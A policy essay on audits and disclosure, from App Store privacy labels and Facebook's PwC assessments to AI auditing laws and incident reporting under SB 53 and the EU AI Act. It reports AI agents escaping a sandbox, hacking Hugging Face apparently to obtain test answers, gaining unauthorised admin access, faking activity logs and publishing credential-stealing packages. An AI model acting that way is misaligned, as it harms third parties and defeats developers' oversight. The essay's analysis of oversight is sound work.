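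Since December 2020, Apple has required a short privacy label on each app's App Store page. These labels address the complaint that nobody has time to read a privacy policy, but developers fill them in themselves, and Apple doesn't promise that they are correct. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps. Among those whose labels said they collected no data, about 80% contained tracking software and about 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as someone opened them. Contact alone doesn't prove that a label was false, because Apple's definition of collecting data leaves out some brief uses, but that exception probably doesn't cover most of those apps.

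A false label may do more harm than a false policy, since people are more likely to read it and rely on it.

### Seals that sites paid for

An outside body can check claims on the public's behalf, but how well it does so depends largely on who pays it. In the 2000s, websites could pay a company called TRUSTe to certify their privacy practices and then display its seal. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009), the economist Benjamin Edelman assessed sites using ratings from a security service that looked for spam, harmful downloads and similar problems. By this measure, 2.5% of popular sites were untrustworthy, compared with 5.4% of those with TRUSTe's seal.

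A seal helps a dubious site much more than a well-known shop that customers already trust, so dubious sites will be especially keen to buy one if the certifier's standards are low. TRUSTe also earned its fees from the sites it certified, so expelling a site cost it money. Edelman found that sites certified by the Better Business Bureau's stricter online programme were slightly more trustworthy than average, so seals can work if they are hard enough to get.

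TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified site each year. In 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping that check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000.

### The Facebook assessments

Facebook's 2011 settlement with the FTC required an outside professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). During this period, a personality quiz on Facebook gathered data on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken it. The quiz's creator passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The *Guardian* reported on Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in December 2015. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively, and the public version didn't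 mention Cambridge Analytica.

The scope of the assessment helps explain this. PwC had to judge whether the privacy controls listed by Facebook's managers were suitable and whether they worked. A control requiring outside developers to accept rules on how they used data could work as designed even if a developer accepted the rules and then sold the data.

PwC also relied on what Facebook told it. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), the lawyer Megan Gray explains that these assessments were not audits in the usual sense. Managers made a statement about their own controls, and the assessor gave an opinion on that statement, sometimes citing little evidence beyond the company's own account.

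Facebook chose PwC, with the FTC's approval, and paid for the work. Nobody has shown that this influenced PwC's conclusions, and a firm paid by someone else might also have missed the problem. But an assessor who hopes for 20 years of repeat business has a reason not to ask for more than the order requires.

An earlier assessment, by PwC in 2013, did warn that there was only limited evidence that Facebook had checked how certain partners that made phones and other devices handled its users' data. The FTC received this finding, but it was blacked out in the public version, so journalists and researchers could not ask what the agency was doing about it until the *New York Times* reported the finding in November 2018.

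When the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019, it also changed the rules for assessments. The assessor must now gather facts and run tests independently, without relying mainly on managers' statements. Facebook must not mislead the assessor, and the FTC can have the assessor removed.

### Food labels

Government checks can also fail, even when the test is as simple as measuring the vitamins in food. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples of food products. According to Shen and colleagues, labels on 48% of the products misstated the vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which shares responsibility for food labels, later gave up trying to verify labels by random sampling.

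That left much of the work to competitors, who can sue over misleading labels under federal law. Shen and colleagues give the example of POM Wonderful, a juice company that sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate and blueberry juice. The suit was only a partial success, although they call it a success. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2014, but a jury sided with Coca-Cola two years later.

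AI companies' statements about training data are harder to check than vitamin labels. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a finished model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it received the pay the company reported. A regulator would need to see the company's records or hear from a worker or supplier who knew a statement was false.

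### Who checks an AI developer

California and New York don't require anyone to check a developer's disclosures. Both states require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but Latham & Watkins notes that developers write this policy themselves and don't have to undergo an audit. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits, according to Mission Local. In August 2026, about seven months after California's current law, SB 53, took effect, the chair of the state Assembly's privacy committee said it was unclear whether any company was complying with it.

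The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Cooley (2026) sees this as a possible next phase of AI regulation and compares it with the audits the EU requires of large online platforms. Under the law as enacted, the duty to have a safety framework begins the same day, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine.

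The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including the full text behind anything the developer has blacked out. The report has to include:

- whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties on disclosure and safety frameworks
- any significant departures, with reasons and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls
- the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest

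These duties include following the framework, making only necessary redactions, and not misleading the public about catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor could therefore catch abuses that nobody in California has a clear duty to look for. But the required audit doesn't cover the duty to report critical safety incidents, which is in a different part of the law. And if Halden, the invented developer from earlier, has promised very little in its framework, an auditor can confirm that it kept every promise without showing that its models are safe.

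Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and Attorney General. Both can request the report, but the bill again mentions redactions, so it doesn't clearly entitle them to the full version. A developer that skips the audit faces the same maximum fines as it would for other violations, according to bill text from the Illinois General Assembly.

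Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to have outsiders test their models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* quotes the commitment, which calls for "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" in addition to the company's own tests. An evaluator can find a danger that a compliance audit might miss because the company's framework doesn't mention it.

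*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions to the commitment. A company doesn't need outside evaluators if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already meets the code, or if it can't find anyone qualified. The second exemption is reasonable for a small company, but it will apply more often if governments do nothing to increase the supply of evaluators.

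*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission on a draft of the code, objected to giving evaluators enough time, engineering support and computing power, along with "non-restrictive" access to models, arguing that these demands went far beyond current norms. They did, but those norms came from voluntary arrangements in which the companies decided what outsiders could see.

California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which will assess the risks of AI systems. The summary on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page still describes a state commission on AI safety, but the final text printed below it doesn't create one. The law states that no developer has to hire a verification organisation, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's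 *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary.

The developer can choose its auditor and pay it at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from the model, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives developers a reason to get an audit, but also a reason to choose a lenient auditor, since a judge without technical training may not be able to tell a demanding audit from an easy one.

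A companion law will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft also barred them from taking one for 12 months afterwards, but lawmakers dropped that rule. Because SB 53 doesn't require audits, California will have rules for auditing frontier developers before it requires those developers to hire an auditor.

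### An investigation on the company's terms

AI companies have given outside researchers considerable access without any law requiring it. In the first half of 2026, the nonprofit METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them (METR's *Progress Report* (2026)). The resulting report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

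After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is unusually open about the terms of their work.

OpenAI limited the researchers to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the first date because it believed a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems then, and the last because it was the date of the final significant attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had said publicly that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July, but the researchers couldn't investigate either.

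The two sides agreed on seven questions, most of them about what the agents did and why. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but had said almost nothing about the company's organisational failures.

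Within those limits, the researchers could test and challenge what OpenAI gave them. They first worked with about 285 records of agents' activity that the company had selected. When they pointed out in drafts that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more records, bringing the total to about 1,300. To check whether the records were complete, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the records of the agents that had sent them. They concluded that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. PwC's published assessments of Facebook included no comparable checks.

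METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free use of its models. The researchers had only six days on site and more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis. Copies of this model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the model made errors and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

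OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the final text. For example, it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, so the researchers paraphrased others. They state that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, except where they say so. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Although they stand by their conclusions, they say in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

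*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* was only partly independent. The researchers reached their own conclusions and published many embarrassing details, but OpenAI decided which parts of its conduct they could judge and left out the parts most relevant to whether it had kept its safety promises. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, which goes too far.

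Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the researchers' 91-page one. The researchers hadn't seen OpenAI's account before publication and had no mandate to verify it, but readers could easily assume that they had verified it.

### Employees as a check

Employees can notice problems that an outside investigator has agreed not to examine. They may know that the company skipped a test or that executives ignored a test result. SB 53 bars a developer from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. An employee who is punished for reporting can sue, and a court can order the company to stop and to pay the employee's legal fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. Once the employee shows that the report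 contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way without the report.

SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The California Governor's Office (2025) described it more broadly, announcing that the law "protects whistleblowers who disclose significant health and safety risks". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought.

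Suppose an engineer whose job is to make Halden's model run faster discovers that someone has deleted a bad test result. Assessing risk isn't part of that job, so SB 53's protection probably doesn't apply. California's general whistleblower law might help, because it protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities. But it offers much less protection to an engineer who believes a model is dangerous but can't point to a law that Halden has broken. This could easily happen, because SB 53 sets no maximum level of risk.

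Illinois uses the same narrow definition of a protected employee. Large developers there must let these employees report anonymously within the company and must update them every month. The employees can also use the Attorney General's hotline. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. In the EU, the experts who led work on the code's safety chapter asked for a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office (Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), and the Commission opened one in November 2025.

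Whistleblowers can't replace regular audits, because they risk their careers and may see only part of the problem. They are most useful when an auditor or regulator can demand documents to follow up on their reports.

### What an audit needs

The cases above suggest four conditions for a useful audit. The auditor needs access to the underlying evidence, or they can only repeat what managers say. Someone other than the company must set the scope, or the company can leave out its worst decisions. The auditor's income must not depend on pleasing the company. Enough of the report must be public for outsiders to notice when a regulator ignores a warning. The table compares four arrangements.

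| | Access | Who sets the scope | Who chooses and pays | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook assessments before 2019 | Largely documents and statements from managers | FTC order, applied to controls Facebook chose | Facebook, with FTC approval of the assessor | Redacted report |
| METR and Redwood review | Data from OpenAI, with more on request | Agreement with OpenAI, which set the dates | OpenAI invited the reviewers; no fee, but free use of its models | Report after OpenAI's redactions |
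| Illinois audit | Everything reasonably necessary | The law, applied to the developer's own framework | Developer; fee can't depend on the result | Summary and redacted report |
| EU Code evaluation | The model | The code | Developer | Summary if needed to assess or reduce risk |

Illinois does best on access and publication and worst on how auditors are paid. A rule against tying the fee to the result stops an obvious bribe, but an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract.

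An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compared this system with one in which auditors were assigned to factories at random, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and factories also reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much payment mattered by itself. Measuring smoke is also easier than assessing an AI model, where an auditor has more room to be lenient without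 obviously lying.

Illinois could copy much of this. Large developers could pay into a state fund, and the state could assign an auditor to each developer and have a second team repeat part of each audit. California could draw auditors from SB 813's designated organisations if it later made audits compulsory.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce experts

Most companies the laws cover could easily afford an audit, though it would be expensive for the smallest. Suppose a thorough audit needs 20 specialists for a year at $400,000 each, or $8 million in total. That would be 1.6% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but 0.06% for OpenAI, which had revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. A less intensive audit for companies near the threshold would reduce the difference.

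Companies also worry that audits will expose their secrets. The METR and Redwood researchers had access to more than a thousand unredacted records inside OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI then removed what it considered sensitive from the report. An auditor can therefore see confidential material without publishing it. Illinois lets developers require on-site review and restrict copying and note-taking. A ban on notes could make an audit useless, though, because auditors can't compare a thousand records from memory. A regulator should be able to overrule such restrictions.

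The hardest problem is finding enough people with the expertise to audit AI. The technology trade group CCIA has argued that no credible independent system for auditing AI exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. METR's reliance on a few people and an error-prone AI model partly supports this view. But requiring audits would also draw more people into the work, since few specialists will train for a job that no company has to pay for. Illinois has given companies and auditors about 18 months' notice. Governments can also hire evaluators themselves. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter wanted 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, and noted that Britain's AI Security Institute had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by hiring faster and paying more than government usually does.

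Auditors would have very few possible clients even if there were more experts. An accounting firm that loses one customer has thousands of others, but a firm that specialises in frontier AI might have fewer than ten, and could lose a large share of its income by offending one. It is therefore more important here than in ordinary accounting that auditors are paid independently of the companies they audit. Auditors can save time by using AI to read documents, but they shouldn't have to rely on a model built by the company they are auditing. A rival's model would avoid that conflict, but the company could reasonably object to its secrets passing through a competitor's servers. An openly available model running on the auditor's own computers would solve both problems, though it would be somewhat less capable.

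## Reporting breaches and AI incidents

A safety framework describes what a company generally does, so the company can be vague without writing anything false. An incident report describes a specific event. The company can still hide the event or argue that the law doesn't cover it, but it can't comply by describing its general approach. Privacy law has required reports of data breaches for more than twenty years, and researchers have measured their effect on the harm they are meant to prevent.

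### Letters about stolen data

In 2003 California became the first state to make organisations tell people when an outsider had obtained their personal information. By the end of 2009, 45 states had similar laws, and all 50 have one today. A company must follow the law of the state where each affected person lives, so an Oregon shop that loses Californians' data must notify them under California's law.

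*Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) describes two ways breach disclosure laws could reduce identity theft. People who are notified of a breach can protect themselves, for example by freezing their credit reports. Companies can also spend more on security to avoid having to send notices.

Many people do nothing when they are notified of a breach. Romanosky and colleagues cite a finding that 44% of identity theft victims ignored breach letters. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring they were offered.

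Notification laws put pressure on companies even if nobody opens the letters. A company that loses data has to pay for postage, call centres and often credit monitoring, and it may face bad headlines. The retailer TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million for a breach it disclosed in 2007, which affected more than 47 million customer records. The highest penalty cap that Romanosky and colleagues mention for breaking a notification law was $500,000, in Florida, so the breach and its aftermath could harm a company much more than a state penalty. Schneier argues in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that the laws make companies bear costs that would otherwise fall on other people.

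However, the shame of disclosing a breach has a limited effect on companies. One study found that a company's share price fell by 0.6% on the day it disclosed a privacy breach, and the effect didn't last. TJ Maxx's quarterly profits were up 47% a year after it announced its breach.

### The effect on identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues estimate that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. In a working version of their paper, which puts the figure at 5.7%, they grouped the complaints that consumers in each state made to the FTC between 2002 and 2009 into half-year periods. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare what happened in a state after its law took effect with what happened in states that didn't yet have one. They adjusted for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and related laws.

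A notification law makes companies reveal breaches they would once have kept quiet, so the number of recorded breaches can rise even if security improves. That makes the number a poor measure of the law's effect on security.

The estimate is uncertain. In the working version, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7% to 9.8%. Schneier reports that an earlier draft, which used data up to 2007, found a reduction of only 2%. Many victims never complain to the FTC, and others may have complained only because a letter alerted them, which would hide some of the benefit. The result held, however, when the researchers adjusted for news coverage of identity theft.

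It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Romanosky and colleagues describe it as a reduction in identity theft caused by breaches, but their data cover all identity theft. If breaches caused 35% of identity theft, the highest share they cite, a 6.1% fall in the total would mean the laws prevented about 17% of the thefts that began with a breach. That would be a large effect for laws that mostly require notification letters, and some of the fall may have had other causes.

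The effect also seems to have been brief. It was detectable a year after a state adopted its law, but no longer detectable six months after that. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that people may have been more careful at first and then grown used to the letters, as Cate had warned they would. This would be notification fatigue, which resembles consent fatigue, except that people ignore a warning instead of agreeing to a request.

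The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit, recorded 421 breaches in 2011 and 1,579 in 2017, so people now have more warnings they might ignore. But not everyone ignores them, and people may still accept free help even if they rarely punish the company by leaving. In a survey the RAND Corporation published in 2016, 62% of people who had received a breach notice said they accepted free credit monitoring, while only 11% stopped dealing with the company.

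### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers, and ran them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, apparently to find the answers to the test.

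Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. KQED reported that OpenAI connected the attack to its own test only later. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The public therefore learned of the attack from the two companies, not from a regulator.

California's breach law would not have filled this gap, because it applies to the organisation that held the data, and only if someone obtained personal information. In July it was still unclear whether the models had taken data about Hugging Face's customers. If they had, Hugging Face might have had to write to those customers, but the law would not have required OpenAI to reveal that its models had carried out the intrusion.

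SB 53 applies to the developer. But Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

### Testing the attack against SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) recognises four types of critical safety incident, and three of them clearly don't fit:

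- Theft or alteration of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. There were no reports of either.
- Loss of control also counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was hurt.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk comes closer, because the definition of that risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The July attack was both. But the risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and nothing suggests losses on that scale.

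The fourth type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Mission Local reports that some of the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which sounds like this type of incident. SB 53 excludes evaluations only in its clause on deception, and only when they are "designed to elicit this behavior". That is narrower than the reading in KQED and Mission Local, which both suggest that the law didn't apply because the attack began during an evaluation. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so the exclusion shouldn't apply to the falsified logs unless OpenAI also designed the test to see whether models would falsify them.

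The deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and whether it did is harder to settle. Someone who thought OpenAI should have reported the attack could argue that agents able to escape, work together and hide their actions might do far more damage next time. OpenAI could reply that it had turned off the usual safeguards and that the models were only trying to get the answers to a test. Both arguments are reasonable, and the developer is the first to decide which one to accept.

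Snow spoke before late August, when METR and Redwood Research published their account of the agents' behaviour, so his answer is weak evidence of how the office would treat the falsified logs now.

The emergency office later defended the law, telling Mission Local that companies shouldn't have to report every cybersecurity problem under SB 53. This is sensible as a general rule, since the state's AI specialists probably don't need to know when a criminal steals an employee's password at an AI company. But in July the company's own models carried out the attack. Officials could learn a great deal from such an attack even though nobody died, and helping them learn is one of SB 53's main purposes.

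### OpenAI asks for a wider law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the proposal would require developers to monitor these models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined such incidents as behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

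OpenAI's proposed definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but it is too closely tailored to that attack. It would not cover a model that disabled monitoring inside its own company, because the model would not have bypassed a third party's controls. It also would not cover the theft of a model's weights.

Stricter rules might also help OpenAI against smaller competitors. The company has said its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Darren Kimura, a chief executive who spoke to Quiroz-Gutierrez, pointed out that competitors may find such costs harder to absorb. This is a reason to examine the cybersecurity requirements carefully, but it is a much weaker objection to incident reports, which cost little to write compared with training a frontier model.

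### The same attack in New York and Europe

New York's shorter, 72-hour deadline would make no difference if the attack wasn't reportable. New York took much of its amended law from California's, so the July attack would probably raise the same doubts there. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of very serious harm. OpenAI would have found it harder to argue that the attack fell outside that version.

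New York's AI office could still widen the duty by writing new rules.

The EU's position is more complicated. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents", which it defines by their results:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
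- serious harm to property or the environment

The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) explains that lawmakers wrote this definition for AI products with a specific purpose. They added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT but didn't adapt the definition. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and no public information points to a serious enough breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the AI Act didn't require OpenAI to report the attack.

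The European Commission reads it more broadly. Its guidelines include serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, has similar wording. One of the Commission's examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which suggests the model can be the attacker as well as the target. Neither document binds a court, but the Institute for Law & AI finds this reading persuasive because the reports are meant to tell regulators about dangers that only the companies can see.

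The AI Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. An internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release was most responsible for the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, during the incident. Sol's involvement probably brought the attack under the AI Act, and a useful report would then have to describe the internal model too. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the attack.

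| Rules | Was the July attack reportable? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No, according to the emergency office, though the clause on deception leaves room for argument | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, if it had been in force | Doubtful, for similar reasons | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, read literally | Probably not, because there was no physical damage | Without undue delay |
| EU guidelines and Code of Practice | Probably yes, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days under the code |

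OpenAI did report the attack to the EU's AI Office. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company didn't report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The company may have decided that the law didn't cover these incidents, and the vague definition makes that decision hard to challenge.

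When a company reports an incident under the EU code, officials get more information than they would in California. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists the required contents, including the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. The company must send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days. Under SB 53, a report must include the date, a "short and plain" description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use, but follow-up reports are optional.

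### Setting the threshold

A high reporting threshold can mean that officials receive no reports. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the threshold when SB 53 passed. The legislature was preparing for something worse than had happened by then. The law could therefore work as written without giving officials the early warnings that would help them prevent a disaster.

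A low threshold can produce more reports than officials can use. OpenAI had more than 80 losses of control during testing, according to the attorney general's lawsuit. If ten developers each reported 200 such events a year, and an official needed a day to review each one, the state would need about nine full-time reviewers, which is affordable. But if developers had to file a separate report for each action, the attack on Hugging Face alone would have generated more than 17,000 reports. Lawmakers need to define what counts as a single incident, as well as how serious it must be to require a report.

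Defining a reportable incident can take a long time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure still had no settled definition four years later.

The right threshold also depends on the purpose of the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and treats the policy goal and the degree of harm that triggers a report as separate design choices. Regulators who want to punish companies for injuries can reasonably wait for an injury, but those who want to learn may find a near miss just as useful. Romanosky and colleagues found no extra reduction in identity theft under stricter breach laws, including those with a lower threshold for notification. That finding doesn't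 settle the threshold for AI incidents, because letters to consumers serve a different purpose from reports to specialists.

The Institute for Law & AI recommends basing the duty on observable events. Under its proposal, a developer would have to report the theft of unreleased weights, a model that gets around its controls, or an autonomous cyberattack, even if no one was hurt. A company could decide whether it had to report without predicting a catastrophe. The duty would cover all of a frontier developer's foundation models, which matters because the public evidence doesn't show whether the main model behind the July attack exceeded the computing threshold.

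Developers would also have to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents. Otherwise, a company could report fewer incidents by monitoring its models less. Companies would have more reason to do this if their reports could be used as evidence in court, and California's attorney general has already cited OpenAI's disclosures in his lawsuit. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that Europe could treat developers more leniently if they report all their incidents, much as aviation regulators protect people who report mistakes. Such protection should cover only the act of reporting. If it also covered the conduct that caused the incident, a careless company could escape responsibility by reporting it.

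California may soon change its definition. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, cited AI agents that had defeated security protocols. The order led to the November recommendations, which included wider incident reporting. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that four lawmakers have drafted bills based on those recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised "full incident reporting" but hasn't said which incidents that would include.

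### Telling the state and telling the public

A breach letter puts pressure on a company partly because customers and journalists can see it. A confidential report under SB 53 creates no bad publicity unless someone reveals it, so its value depends on what officials do with it.

SB 53 requires the emergency office to review the reports that developers submit, but doesn't authorise it to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The office can share reports with other parts of government, but it has no clear authority to warn another developer whose test environment has the same weakness.

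California could publish a short notice soon after an incident and withhold technical details that could help attackers until the company has fixed the problem. The notice could name the developer, the type of incident and anyone outside the company who was affected. Hugging Face's customers would then not have to depend on OpenAI to disclose an incident voluntarily.

For now, the public will have to rely largely on the emergency office's first yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, due in 2027. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the summary can't include anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to leave out even basic details to avoid identifying a company.

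The summary could still show how many incidents qualified and which types were most common. It won't necessarily mention the attack on Hugging Face, because the office decided it didn't qualify. A total of zero would be especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that the models caused no incidents, that companies failed to notice or report them, or that the definition excluded what companies found. New York City's hiring law created the same uncertainty when employers posted no audits.

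A rising total in later years would also be hard to interpret. As with data breaches, the number could go up because companies got better at detecting incidents or because the legislature widened the definition. The emergency office could make the figures more useful by also publishing how many of the reports it received didn't qualify, and why.

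## When disclosure has changed what companies do

Some disclosure laws have a better record than privacy notices. Since the 1930s, American companies that sell shares to the public have had to report their profits, losses and financial risks in a standard format, and investors use those reports to decide what to buy. If disclosure works only under some conditions, legislators who want it to work for AI need to know which ones.

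*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares 18 policies, ranging from financial reports to registers of sex offenders, and concludes that they frequently fail. An earlier paper, *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004), explains success and failure with a cycle of six steps:

1. A law requires companies to disclose something.
2. They publish information that people didn't have before.
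3. Readers notice it and work out what it means for them.
4. Readers act differently.
5. The companies notice.
6. The companies change what they do.

The cycle can break at any step, but Fung and colleagues think it most often depends on whether the information fits into decisions people already make. Home buyers have a reason to care about pollution from a nearby factory, but estate agents don't display the figures, so few buyers see them in time. The company also has to care about the reader's response. And readers may respond in ways the legislature didn't want, as when dieters used nutrition labels to pick low-fat foods that were high in calories.

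Fung and colleagues rated eight American laws. They judged financial reporting, restaurant hygiene grades and mortgage data highly effective, and food labels, toxic chemical reports and workplace hazard warnings moderately effective. They found that hospital report cards and advance notice of factory closures did little. Telling workers 60 days ahead that their plant would close didn't create the new jobs they needed.

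### The Toxics Release Inventory

After a chemical accident killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, Congress passed a law in 1986 requiring American factories to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. The government publishes these figures as the Toxics Release Inventory. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) reports that releases recorded in the inventory fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994. *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (EPA, 2025) reports a further 54% fall from 1998 to 2023, although *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term* (Borst, 2025) notes a rise of about 10% from 2021 to 2023.

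Part of the early fall in reported releases came from factories that no longer had to report. A factory doesn't have to report a chemical if it uses less than a certain amount. If the limit were 10,000 pounds a year, a factory that cut its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 could stop reporting while releasing almost as much as before. *What do we really know?* (Bennear, 2008) estimates that this effect could account for up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts.

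Some of the remaining figures look unreliable too. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared them with readings from government air monitors and found that the monitors didn't always show the large drops that factories reported. They also looked at the first digits of the reported numbers. In many kinds of real measurements, about 30% of values begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. The figures for lead and nitric acid didn't follow this pattern, which suggests that some factories estimated poorly.

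The inventory also measures releases by weight, although a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Journalists used the totals to name the "worst polluters", so managers had a reason to cut the heaviest releases. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp found in *Information Disclosure Policy* that when states republished the data for local factories, the pounds released fell but the health risk hardly changed.

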